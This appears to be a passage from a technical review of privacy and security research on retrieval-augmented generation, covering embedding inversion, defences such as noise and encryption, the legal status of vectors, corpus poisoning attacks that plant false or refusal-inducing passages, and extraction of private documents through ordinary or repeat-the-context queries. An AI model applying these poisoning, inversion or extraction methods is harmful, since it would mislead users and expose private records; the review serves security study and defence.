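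*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduced ZSinvert, a method that removed the need to train an inversion model for each embedding model. An ordinary language model proposes next words, and the program keeps the partial texts whose embeddings lie closest to the target embedding. It then prompts the model for sentences similar to the best result and searches again. A separate correction model, which needs training only once, can improve the wording. Inverting one web passage took 90 seconds on a single graphics processor.

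ZSinvert's drawback is looser wording. For example, it produced "with a price tag of around $450 for a 45-foot tree" from a passage saying that removing a 45-foot tree costs around $450. Word overlap with the originals stayed at about 50 for passages of 16 to 128 tokens. Zhang and colleagues also inverted emails from Enron, a defunct energy company, and used GPT-4 to check whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original. GPT-4 flagged 82% to 92% of them, depending on the embedding model. This test is lenient, since a correct guess at the topic would count as a leak, though the topic itself may be confidential.

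ZSinvert still has to query the embedding model. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement too. The attacker has a set of vectors from an unknown model, but no matching texts and no way to query the model. The paper's method, vec2vec, translates the vectors into the embedding space of a model the attacker has. The attacker can then apply a method such as ZSinvert to the translated vectors.

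Translation without examples is possible because different embedding models arrange meanings in similar ways. If two texts lie close together in one model's space, they tend to lie close together in another's. Vec2vec trains networks to map both spaces into a shared one and back, under several constraints:

- Translated vectors must be hard to tell apart from genuine vectors of the known model.
- A vector translated there and back must return to where it started.
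- The distances between vectors must stay about the same.

For Wikipedia-style text, the translated vector was closer to its true counterpart than to any of about 8,000 alternatives in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. Results were weaker for medical records. Jha and colleagues compared each translated record with 2,673 disease descriptions and picked the ten closest. When the two models were built on different underlying networks, at least one of the ten was correct for 9% to 36% of records. With the right embedding model the figure was 76% to 100%, so an attacker who doesn't know the model is still at a considerable disadvantage. In a sample of 50 Enron emails, the translated vectors revealed some information from as many as 80%, again as judged by a language model and only for some pairs of models.

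Vec2vec also needs many vectors. It found the right counterpart 81% of the time with 50,000 vectors from the unknown model, but only 1% of the time with 10,000. A stolen index of a few thousand documents would probably be too small.

An attacker may be able to identify the unknown model instead. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, do so from search results alone, without seeing a vector or a score. They assume that the documents are public and that the model is on a list of known candidates. The attacker indexes the same documents with each candidate, sends the same queries to all of them and compares the results using the Jaccard index:

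J = (documents in both result sets) / (documents in either result set)

If the live system returns documents 1, 2 and 3 and a candidate model returns 1, 2 and 4, they share two of four distinct documents, so J is 2/4 and the attacker rules that candidate out. Odd queries, such as random letters or "Short answer only", can quickly separate the candidates. Keeping the model's name secret is therefore weak protection for a service that searches public documents, although users' queries may be private.

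The length limit may not hold for every index either. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) studies indices that store many vectors for each page image, and so keep far more numbers per page than the single-vector indices in the earlier tests.

### Noise and quantization

The simplest defence is to add a small random number to each number in the vector. Morris and colleagues tested how this affects search and vec2text on GTR embeddings. They measured search quality with NDCG@10, which scores how well a search ranks its top ten results, and reconstruction with BLEU, which scores matching sequences of words from 0 to 100.

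| Noise level | Search quality | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

A noise level of 0.01 looks ideal, since search loses 2% of its quality and vec2text nearly fails. Adding noise of level λ to a vector of length 1 with d numbers leaves a cosine similarity to the original of about 1 / √(1 + dλ²). With 768 numbers, the similarity is 0.96 at a level of 0.01, which is close enough for search, but falls to 0.34 at 0.1, which is too low.

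A noisy vector that is still accurate enough for search may also be accurate enough for inversion. Vec2text failed on noisy vectors partly because it had been trained only on clean ones. Zhang and colleagues found that ZSinvert's word overlap on GTR was 54 at a noise level of 0.01, the same as without noise, and dropped to 32 only at 0.1, where search no longer works. Morris and colleagues had warned that their test did not cover an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes such an attack, which trains one network to remove the noise and another to invert the cleaned vectors.

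Quantization stores each number in a vector less precisely. Companies already use it to save space, since storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts the vectors to a quarter of their size. Seputis and colleagues found that 8-bit quantization lowered vec2text's BLEU score from 59 to 19 on one collection and from 36 to 27 on another, while search quality changed by no more than 2% on any of five collections. They used existing inversion models without retraining them on quantized vectors. Since search quality hardly changed, the quantized vectors must still hold most of the meaning, and an attacker who retrained the model on them would probably regain much of the lost score.

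Song and Raghunathan trained the embedding model itself against a simulated attacker, so that it learned to preserve meaning while hiding words or authorship. This reduced the success of inversion by 30% and of authorship inference by 80%, with slightly worse performance on other language tasks. Only those who train their own embedding models can use this defense, which rules out most customers of a commercial service.

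### Encrypting the vectors

Encryption at rest keeps a database's files encrypted on disk, which protects a stolen disk or backup as long as the thief does not also have the key. But a running index has to decrypt vectors to compare them with a query, and it returns results to anyone with permission to search. If a query requests the stored embeddings, as Arceo's and Bisht's sample queries do, the database returns them decrypted.

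An attacker can sometimes recover a stored vector from search scores alone. In the earlier two-number example, document A was at (0.8, 0.6). The query (1, 0) scores 0.8 against it and the query (0, 1) scores 0.6, so the two scores give both numbers. For an embedding of 384 numbers, an attacker needs 384 suitable queries whose vectors they know. The service must also return precise scores, and the document must appear in the results every time. Rounding the scores or leaving them out makes this harder, with little inconvenience to the user.

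Distance-preserving encryption keeps the vectors scrambled while the index runs. The simplest version rotates every vector by the same secret amount. If the secret rotation turns (x, y) into (−y, x), the query (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and document A, (0.8, 0.6), becomes (−0.6, 0.8). Their similarity is still 0.8, so the index returns the same results almost as fast.

The weakness is that a rotation preserves the distances and angles between vectors. An attacker who can plant documents and see the resulting vectors can work out the rotation with linear algebra, using as many linearly independent examples as the vectors have dimensions. Practical schemes add noise to prevent an exact solution, but this reduces search quality somewhat. Without the key, a rotated index also resembles one from an unknown embedding model, which is the case vec2vec addresses. Jha and colleagues report no test on encrypted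 vectors, so how well vec2vec would work on them is an open question.

With homomorphic encryption, a server can add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so it can compute a similarity score that only the key holder can read. Search quality can stay almost the same, but each calculation is often thousands of times slower. The usual shortcuts for searching large indices also stop working, because the server cannot determine which cluster of vectors is nearest to the query. The method suits a few thousand sensitive records better than a search over millions of documents.

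Trusted hardware is faster. The processor keeps the database's memory encrypted and decrypts it only inside the chip, so the hosting company's staff cannot read the vectors directly from memory. Search quality does not change, and the slowdown is usually modest. But the customer has to trust the chip maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips. Neither method restricts what an authorized user can learn from the results.

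A company can also remove names and account numbers from a text before embedding it. No inversion method can then recover them from the vector, but a search for a customer's name will no longer find that customer's messages. In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) review 72 papers on privacy in retrieval-augmented generation. They say that if a system needs personal details to find the right passage, its engineers may have to apply the protection after retrieval. They also find a gap between proposed protections and mature ones.

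### Whether a vector is personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. Researchers have recovered most of the names in a set of hospital notes from their vectors with a few days of computing. For short texts, it is now hard for a company to argue, as it could before 2020, that nobody is likely to turn a vector back into a name. Morris and colleagues conclude that embeddings deserve the same protection as raw text, "technically and perhaps legally".

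Often the question does not depend on inversion. In Kathole's demonstration, the agent's memory is filed under a customer number. A vector stored beside that number relates to a known customer even if nobody can recover any text from it. Attribute inference could also add facts the customer never disclosed.

Vectors may not count as personal data for a hosting company that receives nothing else. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that pseudonymized data is not always personal data for every recipient. It depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. A host could argue that it does not know which embedding model its customer used, but vec2vec weakens that defence for large collections.

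Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, hold that the questions of legal basis and retention change each time a system transforms information or infers something new from it. On that view, permission to store a customer's message does not automatically cover every use of its embedding. If the vector is personal data, the customer's right to erasure also covers it and its copies. Some companies delete the original texts and keep only the embeddings to reduce the personal data they hold, but Elaasar and Lopes point out that they may still be holding text that someone can recover.

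## Passages planted in vector indices, from 2023

An attacker can use the same kind of search as embedding inversion to write a passage whose embedding is close to those of likely questions, then plant it in the index. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* that a few such passages could appear in the search results for thousands of questions the attacker had never seen.

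### One passage for many questions

Zhong and colleagues assumed an attacker who could add passages to the collection and had the parameters of its embedding model. As *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) notes, the attacker also had a full training set of queries. The attack looks for the passage a with the highest average score against those n queries:

a* = the passage a that maximizes (1/n) × Σ E(qᵢ) · E(a)

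E is the embedding, and the dot is the sum of products in the numerator of the cosine formula. The best passage points in the direction of the queries' average. For example, the queries (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have the average (0.8, 0.4). A passage vector of length 1 in that direction is about (0.89, 0.45) and scores 0.89 against both queries.

The search starts from a random passage in the collection. At each step the program picks one token and uses the model's gradients, which measure how small changes affect the score, to estimate which replacement would improve it most. After 5,000 steps the passage is 50 tokens of near-gibberish. To write several passages, the attacker groups similar queries and writes one passage for each group.

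The test collection was Natural Questions, which pairs questions typed into Google with about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The table gives the share of unseen questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20.

| Embedding model | 1 planted | 10 planted | 50 planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84% | 98% | 99% |
| Contriever, further trained on web searches | 0.5% | 53% | 81% |
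| ANCE | 1% | 15% | 34% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0% | 4% | 19% |

With 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, at least one appeared in the search results for at least half the questions on every model in the table. The passages also worked in other collections. Fifty passages optimized for Contriever on Natural Questions appeared for 94% of questions about finance. But passages written for one embedding model almost never worked on another, and they had no effect on BM25, a standard keyword search. The attacker therefore has to know which embedding model is in use, and can sometimes identify it from search results alone.

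Gibberish in the results is a nuisance but doesn't give anyone a wrong answer. Zhong and colleagues also tried starting each passage with a fixed conspiracy slogan, which would mislead a person reading the results. Ten such passages still appeared in the results for 60% of questions when the retriever was Contriever. A language model is harder to steer. When another team later ran the gibberish attack against a complete question-answering system, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to only 1% of questions.

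### The retrieval condition and the generation condition

That team was Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, a paper presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Their attacker chooses a question Q and a false answer R. Let D be the stored collection and Γ the planted texts. Write E(Q; D ∪ Γ) for the k texts that the search returns from the poisoned collection, and LLM(Q; C) for the model's answer when its prompt contains the texts C. Each planted text P should meet two conditions:

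- **Retrieval:** P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ), meaning that the search returns P for the question.
- **Generation:** LLM(Q; {P}) = R, meaning that the model gives the false answer when P is its only source.

The retrieval condition is strictly necessary, since a text that never reaches the prompt cannot change the answer. The generation condition is more of a rule of thumb. The prompt usually contains other texts besides P, and the model may base its answer on those instead, but a text that fails to produce the intended answer on its own is unlikely to do so alongside others.

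The search must return a planted passage, and the passage must lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer. These conditions can conflict, because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. When Zou and colleagues planted copies of each question, the search returned all of them, but the model gave the chosen answer to only 3% of questions. When they planted only false statements, the search returned about half of them, and the model gave the chosen answer to 69% of questions.

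PoisonedRAG therefore builds the planted text P from two parts, P = S ⊕ I, where ⊕ means placing one text after the other. I is the answer part, a statement of about 30 words that supports the false answer R. The attacker has a language model write I, then checks whether a model that reads only I answers R, and tries again if it doesn't. This took fewer than three attempts on average. S is the retrieval part, which brings P close to the question.

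How the attacker writes S depends on what they know. In both versions of the attack, they know the question and can add texts, but they cannot read the collection or query the victim's language model. The black-box attacker has no access to the embedding model either, and simply uses the question as S. The white-box attacker has the embedding model's parameters and looks for something better:

S = the text S′ that maximizes Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I))

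Here f_Q embeds questions, f_T embeds stored texts, and Sim measures the similarity between the two embeddings. The search swaps tokens much as Zhong and colleagues did and takes about 26 seconds per text. It often turns S into a jumble of words.

Knowing the embedding model helped the attacker little. The search returned white-box texts slightly more often, but both versions succeeded on 97% of the Natural Questions dataset. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, the black-box version did better, with 99% against 94%. Zou and colleagues suspect that swapping tokens slightly damages the text's meaning, and that repeating the question also helps to make the model give the attacker's answer. Keeping the embedding model secret therefore gives almost no protection against someone who knows the question.

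The two-number example illustrates the retrieval condition. The query about logging in was (1, 0), and documents A, B and C scored 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Suppose an attacker plants P at (0.96, 0.28). Its length is 1, since 0.96² + 0.28² = 1, so its cosine similarity to the query is 0.96. With k = 2, the model now receives P and A instead of A and B, and has to choose between them if they disagree. If the attacker plants a second text close to P, A drops out as well and the model receives only planted texts.

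### Five planted texts in a five-item context

The main PoisonedRAG experiments worked the same way. Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each of 100 questions per dataset, and the search returned five texts per question. On Natural Questions, 96% of the returned texts were planted, so the model usually received almost no other text. The 97% success rate shows that a model given only false sources will repeat them, which is less surprising than the small number of planted texts suggests.

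Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five texts in the prompt were planted. These are the black-box success rates:

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO (web searches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Even one false text against four others won about half the time. Some of those four may not have contained the answer at all.

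The scoring was somewhat generous, because an attack counted as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output. In one case counted as a success, GPT-4 wrote that John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, but that Andrew Lloyd Webber composed it in reality. When the team checked the answers by hand, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

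When the team tried 1,000 questions it had not targeted, black-box texts appeared in the results for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. A company that tests its chatbot with a general set of questions would therefore probably not notice the attack. A larger collection gave little protection, as the attack succeeded on 95% of the same Natural Questions targets with 21 million Wikipedia passages. It succeeded less often, at 52% to 72%, against an agent that ran its own searches.

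Whether an attacker can plant the texts depends on the source. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that malicious edits could get into 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. For a company's private collection, they assume the attacker is an insider.

### One planted text per question

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that planting five texts per question takes a lot of effort and is easy to notice. Their attack, CorruptRAG, uses only one text per question. The text repeats the question, describes the right answer as outdated, and presents the false answer as the latest information. In a second version, a language model rewrites this text as ordinary prose so that the false claim also affects related questions. For example, a text planted for "What century do we live in?" might also change the answer to "Are we living in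 the 19th century?"

*One Shot Dominance* (2025) introduced AuthChain, which targets questions that combine several facts. Its planted text covers every person, thing and relationship in the question, so it looks more complete than genuine passages that each cover only part of it. The text also attributes the false answer to a suitable institution and includes a recent date.

In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (September 2026) wrote the update as a story in which the old answer was once accepted, invented events overturned it, and several named authorities supposedly agree on the new one. Their example claims that newly catalogued studio contracts show Hugh Grant, not Greg Wise, played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*.

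All three attackers know the question and can add one document for it, but have no access to the stored texts, the embedding model or the victim's language model. CorruptRAG's attacker also needs to know the right answer, which they can get by asking the system beforehand.

| Attack | Language models tested | Success on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, limited to one text | Four OpenAI models | 52–69% |
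| CorruptRAG | The same four | 85–97% |
| AuthChain | Six, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | 74–81% |
| ToxicRAG | Four small models | 86–91% |

The rows for PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG are comparable because they come from one experiment. ToxicRAG had a much easier search problem because its Natural Questions index held only 115 to 127 genuine passages beside 100 planted ones, whereas the full collection has 2.7 million. On MS MARCO, with 9,139 genuine passages, its success rate fell to 61–63%.

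Results also depend heavily on the choice of models and scoring. In tests by Lu and colleagues, the template version of CorruptRAG succeeded on 47% to 58% of Natural Questions, compared with 89% to 97% in its inventors' tests. None of these studies covers the strongest models of 2026. ToxicRAG, the most recent, tested only four models, with four to eight billion parameters.

Lu and colleagues also found that an attack could rank its texts higher and still succeed less often. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG, limited to one text, ranked a planted text first for 90% of questions but succeeded on 30% to 46%. ToxicRAG ranked one first for only 47% of questions but succeeded on 86% to 91%. Once a text was in the prompt, its content seems to have mattered more than its position.

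AuthChain's success rate on HotpotQA with GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 61% when three rounds of related conversation came before the question. The earlier exchanges may have given the model evidence for the right answer. Rewording the question had almost no effect on the success rate.

### Why a claim that other sources are outdated persuades models

Suppose four passages give one answer and a planted fifth gives another. If the fifth simply states its answer, the other four count against it. If it also falsely claims that the answer changed last month, the other four hardly count against it, because old passages with the old answer would still be in the collection whether or not the change had happened.

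Real updates look the same as planted passages that claim to be updates. When a company moves its single sign-on settings to a new page, for example, its old help articles become wrong. One reason for using retrieval is to let newer documents correct what the model learned in training, so a model that ignored every claimed update would be less useful. When the prompt contains only text, the model has no independent way to check which passage is newer.

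Zhang and colleagues attribute CorruptRAG's success to models' tendency to trust recent information. They did not test that explanation directly, although they found that the attack still worked after they removed any one of the words "outdated", "incorrect", "latest" and "correct". *One Shot Dominance* comes closest to testing it, using 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without any documents. The model received a mixture of true and false documents, and the false ones were either plain or rewritten with an institution's endorsement and a recent date. The table shows how often the model gave the false answer.

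| Share of documents that were true | GPT-3.5, plain | GPT-3.5, endorsed and dated | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, endorsed and dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 72% | 18% | 56% |
| 67% | 15% | 52% | 8% | 44% |
| 75% | 8% | 47% | 3% | 46% |

Plain false documents lost nearly all their influence on GPT-4o when true ones outnumbered them three to one. Versions with endorsements and recent dates still swayed it almost half the time. The experiment added both signals together, so its results don't separate the effect of authority from that of recency. Adding more authorities may not help, since Lu and colleagues saw little difference when they varied the number requested from 5 to 25.

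True documents benefit from better presentation too. When three quarters of the documents were false, rewriting the true ones to set out their evidence as a complete chain raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 80% to 88%. An attacker can easily copy the features that make an honest source convincing to a model.

### Questions the attacker cannot predict

The attacks on single answers assume that the attacker knows the question. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) think that an attacker more often knows only the topic, like a company trying to raise its pages in search results. Their attack, GASLITE, takes a fixed statement, such as a negative remark about Harry Potter, and adds 100 tokens chosen to bring its embedding close to those of the target queries. The attacker has the embedding model's parameters and can add passages, but cannot read the collection. They tested the attack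 on nine embedding models and 8.8 million passages.

| What the attacker knows about the queries | Passages planted | Queries with a planted passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | 100%, always in first place |
| The topic, with a sample of queries about it | 10 | More than half, on six of nine models |
| A sample of queries on all subjects | 100 | 5–20% on most models |

These figures measure visibility in the search results, not whether a language model would repeat the statement. Ten passages targeting a single topic amount to about one passage in a million. An attacker who targets queries on any topic needs far more passages and still misses most queries.

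Part of GASLITE's advantage comes from discarding any token replacement that would not survive conversion to text and back. An attacker optimizes tokens but can only plant text, and the victim's system may split that text into different tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that this mismatch was the main reason the method of Zhong and colleagues sometimes did worse than simply copying the query into the passage.

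They also found that Contriever is unusually easy to attack. A single planted passage reached the top ten for every unseen query about a topic. Contriever ranks passages by dot product, without dividing by the lengths of the vectors, and models of this kind were generally more vulnerable. If an attacker could double the length of P in the two-number example, to (1.92, 0.56), its dot product with the query would rise from 0.96 to 1.92 while its cosine similarity stayed the same. Models whose embeddings point in a narrow range of directions were also easier to attack.

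This matters for the earlier results because PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and AuthChain all used Contriever as their main embedding model. However, PoisonedRAG worked nearly as well with ANCE, probably because a text that repeats a question and discusses it ranks highly with almost any embedding model.

Attackers do not always need access to a model's parameters. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025) describes a black-box attack that targets many queries and finds that instructions hidden in planted passages take effect more often when the passages are easier to retrieve.

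An attacker who doesn't know the questions in advance can also use a trigger, a word or topic that activates the planted text. The attacker optimizes the passage to score highly for queries that contain the trigger and poorly for the rest, so ordinary tests are unlikely to find it. Xu and colleagues list several such attacks, including BadRAG, which ties poisoned passages to natural topics, and Phantom, which plants malicious commands that a trigger activates. *One Shot Dominance* classifies both as white-box attacks. Backdoored Retrievers builds the association between trigger and passage into the embedding model during training, so the attacker must be able to influence that training as well as the index.

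In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied medical question answering in 225 combinations of collection, embedding model, query and planted information. They call their attack universal because the planted documents can carry almost any content, including personal information, and reach any user, though the user must ask one of the queries the attacker chose.

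According to Xian and colleagues, the attack works because added content tends to move a document's vector away from the query in a direction that keeps the similarity high. In the two-number example, P differs from the query by 0.28 in the second number but by only 0.04 in the first, so its similarity falls by 0.04. They also found that genuine medical documents often match the queries rather weakly, so planted passages can easily outrank them.

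### Planted refusals

An attacker may want the system to give no answer. The retrieval condition stays the same, but the generation condition requires a refusal instead of the false answer R. This can be easier than getting the model to output a false answer, because many systems already include instructions for when the model should decline to answer. The instructions in the PoisonedRAG experiments, for example, were to reply "I don't know" if the model could not find the answer in the retrieved texts.

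The simplest method is to crowd out the useful passages. When Zou and colleagues filled all five places with copies of the question, the model had no information to answer from and presumably often gave that reply. Other planted texts can cause a refusal even when genuine passages are still in the prompt, for instance by claiming the information is confidential or making a harmless question look dangerous.

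Xu and colleagues name Blocker and MutedRAG as two attacks of this kind. Both begin by inserting text into the collection. According to *One Shot Dominance*, BadRAG can use triggers to extend refusals from one question to a whole topic. A company may be slow to recognize the attack, because a chatbot that cannot answer questions about single sign-on looks like one whose help articles don't cover it.

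### Graphs and page images

Some systems store facts as a graph, with people and things as points and relationships as links, and search it by following links from one fact to the next. A false link between a company and a supposed subsidiary can affect answers about either company and anything the search reaches through them. Xu and colleagues describe GRAGPoison, LogicPoison and TKPA as attacks that manipulate the evidence in a graph or the reasoning based on it. UKPA also lowers the quality of answers across the whole system. In each case, the attacker has to get material into the store before the search runs.

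Other systems store screenshots of document pages, which preserve charts and layout. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2026), in *One Pic Is All It Takes*, planted a single altered image in such a store. One version of the attack produces a false answer to a question or group of questions, and another aims to disrupt the answer to every question.

An attacker has more freedom with an image than with text, because pixel values can change in tiny steps while a token can only be swapped for another. In one set of tests where the attacker knew the models, Shereen and colleagues got the planted image into the top five results in 80% to 100% of cases. Attackers without that knowledge could still target chosen questions, but the systems resisted their attempts to disrupt every answer.

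Research on image stores has since extended to medicine. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an attack that poisons collections of medical images and text without access to the user's query. *FAIRP* (2026) plants only images, which a text-only filter would not inspect.

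## Private documents drawn out by ordinary queries, from 2024

The attackers in this research are authorized users who can only ask questions through a chat box. They cannot plant anything in the store, read the index, see search scores, or steal raw vectors and invert them. In some systems, they retrieve documents that permission rules should have blocked. The attacks also work where the chatbot may use any document to answer any user, but the documents themselves are private.

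Private text can also leak without an attacker. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant asked about the common side effects of radiation therapy. Its answer includes details of an identifiable patient because the search returned that patient's confidential documents.

In their survey, Xu and colleagues distinguish three aims of deliberate attackers. Membership inference tests whether a known record, such as one person's letter at an addiction clinic, is in the store. Targeted extraction recovers a chosen record or kind of information, such as phone numbers. Aggregate extraction copies as much of the store as possible without knowing in advance what it holds, as a competitor might do to a paid support service. A membership test may take 30 queries, while copying a store takes hundreds or thousands, so a defence against copying may do nothing against a membership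 test. Attackers can pursue all three aims against an agent's memory as well as against documents.

### Requests to repeat the retrieved text

In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to extract stored text by asking for it. They used two stores, one with 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients and one with 500,000 Enron emails. Each query combined text on a subject, meant to retrieve related passages, with an instruction to repeat them. The search returned two items per query.

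The method works because the search and the language model process the same query differently. The embedding model turns the whole query into one vector. Words about a disease move that vector towards conversations about the disease, but the search does not carry out the instruction to copy them. The program then puts the retrieved conversations and the query into one prompt. The language model has learned to follow users' instructions, and copying text is a common, innocent request. Usually nothing in the prompt marks the conversations as text that the user must not see.

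Both parts of the query affect its vector, and the more one part affects it, the less the other does. Zeng and colleagues found that queries with a long instruction retrieved fewer different documents, possibly because the instruction made all the queries alike. Without any instruction, the model copied little.

To gather whatever the store held, the team used random web text as the subject. With GPT-3.5 and the emails, 250 queries retrieved 452 different emails, and 116 of the queries produced a word-for-word copy of at least 20 tokens. The attack was reliable, but 452 emails are less than 0.1% of the store. The team also sent 250 queries aimed at particular diseases or at personal details such as phone numbers:

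| Language model | Conversations about the chosen diseases | Personal details from emails |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion parameters | 89 | 107 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13 billion parameters | 41 | 256 |
| GPT-3.5 | 148 | 205 |

Retrieval made a model less likely to repeat its training data, which is the "good" in the title. Without retrieval, 5,000 queries to a small model called GPT-Neo extracted 245 email addresses memorized in training. With retrieval, they extracted between two and four. But when the store held emails, the queries also extracted 20 addresses and 65 phone numbers from it.

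Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, tested ten open models on 1,165 Wikipedia articles that were too new for the models to have memorized. They measured copying with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 100 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Llama 2 Chat scored 80 with 7 billion parameters and 90 with 70 billion, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 99. In a separate comparison, models trained to follow instructions scored 66 points higher on average than the same models without that training.

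In March 2024 the team also attacked 25 custom GPTs, chatbots that people build on ChatGPT by uploading their own files. The chatbots covered fields such as law, finance and medicine. All 25 leaked text from their files, 17 on the first query and the other eight on the second. Each query yielded about 750 words.

The team then tried to copy whole collections with 100 queries each. It recovered 42% of a 77,000-word *Harry Potter* book, or roughly 32,000 words, and 3% of a 1,569,000-word Wikipedia collection, or roughly 50,000 words. The book was an easier target because the model had probably been trained on it and could write questions about every chapter.

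The simplest defence is to tell the model not to repeat its context. When Qi, Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama 3, their measure of how much text the attacker could reconstruct fell only from 88.9% to 87.6%. Changing how the model encodes the position of each text, which was meant to stop it giving the last instruction extra weight, lowered the figure to 58%. Using both defences lowered it to 52%.

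Zeng and colleagues had a second model summarize the retrieved documents first, which cut untargeted extraction by about half. Summarizing did little against targeted queries, and the amount of personal information extracted from the emails rose. A summary keeps whatever is relevant to the question, and the attacker had asked for personal information.

### Questions that only one document answers

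Someone who has a copy of a document may try to find out whether it is in the store. A publisher could do this to check a chatbot for pirated books, but a stranger with a copy of a patient's letter could also learn which clinic holds it.

Earlier membership attacks asked the chatbot outright whether a text was in its context, or had it fill in words missing from the document. Both kinds of query look odd. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use ordinary questions instead:

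1. A language model writes a short description of the document and 30 yes-or-no questions about its details. For a paper on a sensor for spherical robots, one question is whether such robots typically have a sealed outer shell.
2. Another model reads the document and writes down the correct answers.
3. The attacker sends the chatbot each question together with the description, which helps the search find the document if it is there.
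4. The attacker scores the chatbot's answers.

For n questions the score is

score = (correct answers − λ × "I don't know" answers) / n

where λ is a penalty that the attacker chooses, because a chatbot that cannot answer probably lacks the document. Take λ = 1. A chatbot with 26 correct answers and one "I don't know" scores 25/30, or 0.83. One with 14 correct answers and 11 "I don't know" answers scores 3/30, or 0.10. The attacker sets the cut-off by running the same test on similar documents that are known to be absent.

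Two rates describe how well this works. The true positive rate is the share of stored documents that the attacker correctly flags as present. The false positive rate is the share of absent documents that the attacker wrongly flags. Naseh and colleagues used 1,000 stored and 1,000 absent documents from each of three collections. These are the true positive rates at a cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of absent documents, or ten in 1,000:

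| Language model | Consumer health | COVID-19 research | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 90% | 52% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 51% | 29% | 67% |
| Command R, 7 billion parameters | 83% | 30% | 91% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 62% | 26% | 76% |

The attack does worse when the model can answer the questions from its own knowledge, since absent documents then score highly too.

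Half the documents in this test were in the store, which makes the attack look more reliable than it would be if few of them were. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 documents, of which the store holds 100. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the attacker correctly flags 90 documents and wrongly flags 999, so only about 8% of the flagged documents are in the store. The attack is much more informative about a single document that the attacker already has reason to suspect is there. The team also removed near-copies of the absent documents from the collections. If a company's store held an earlier draft of a contract, its system could answer most questions about the final version, and the attacker would wrongly conclude that the store holds the final version.

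Filters that inspect the wording of queries hardly notice this attack. The team compared a classifier built on GPT-4o with Lakera Guard, a commercial detector of malicious prompts:

| Queries | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to repeat, from Zeng and colleagues | 93% | 13% |
| Requests to repeat, from Qi, Zhang and colleagues | 100% | 58% |
| Yes-or-no questions, from Naseh and colleagues | 1% | 5% |

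Lakera Guard also flagged 13% of genuine questions to a medical chatbot, so a clinic using it would block more genuine questions than membership probes.

A defender can look at which documents the queries retrieve instead of how the queries are worded. When the target document was in the store, on average at least 93% of the questions about it retrieved it, or about 28 out of 30. A system could count how often one user retrieves the same document, or look for queries that match one document far better than any other. It should then answer as though the document were absent, because a refusal would confirm that it is there. But a customer working through one manual produces the same pattern, and an attacker can spread 30 questions over several accounts.

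### Copying a store with harmless questions

In December 2024, *Pirates of the RAG* automated extraction with a freely available language model that kept searching for parts of the store it had not yet reached. The attack still relied on telling the chatbot to output its context. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) dropped that instruction in *Silent Leaks*. Their attack, IKEA, uses only questions an ordinary user might ask, such as how doctors diagnose genetic disorders, and collects the facts in the answers.

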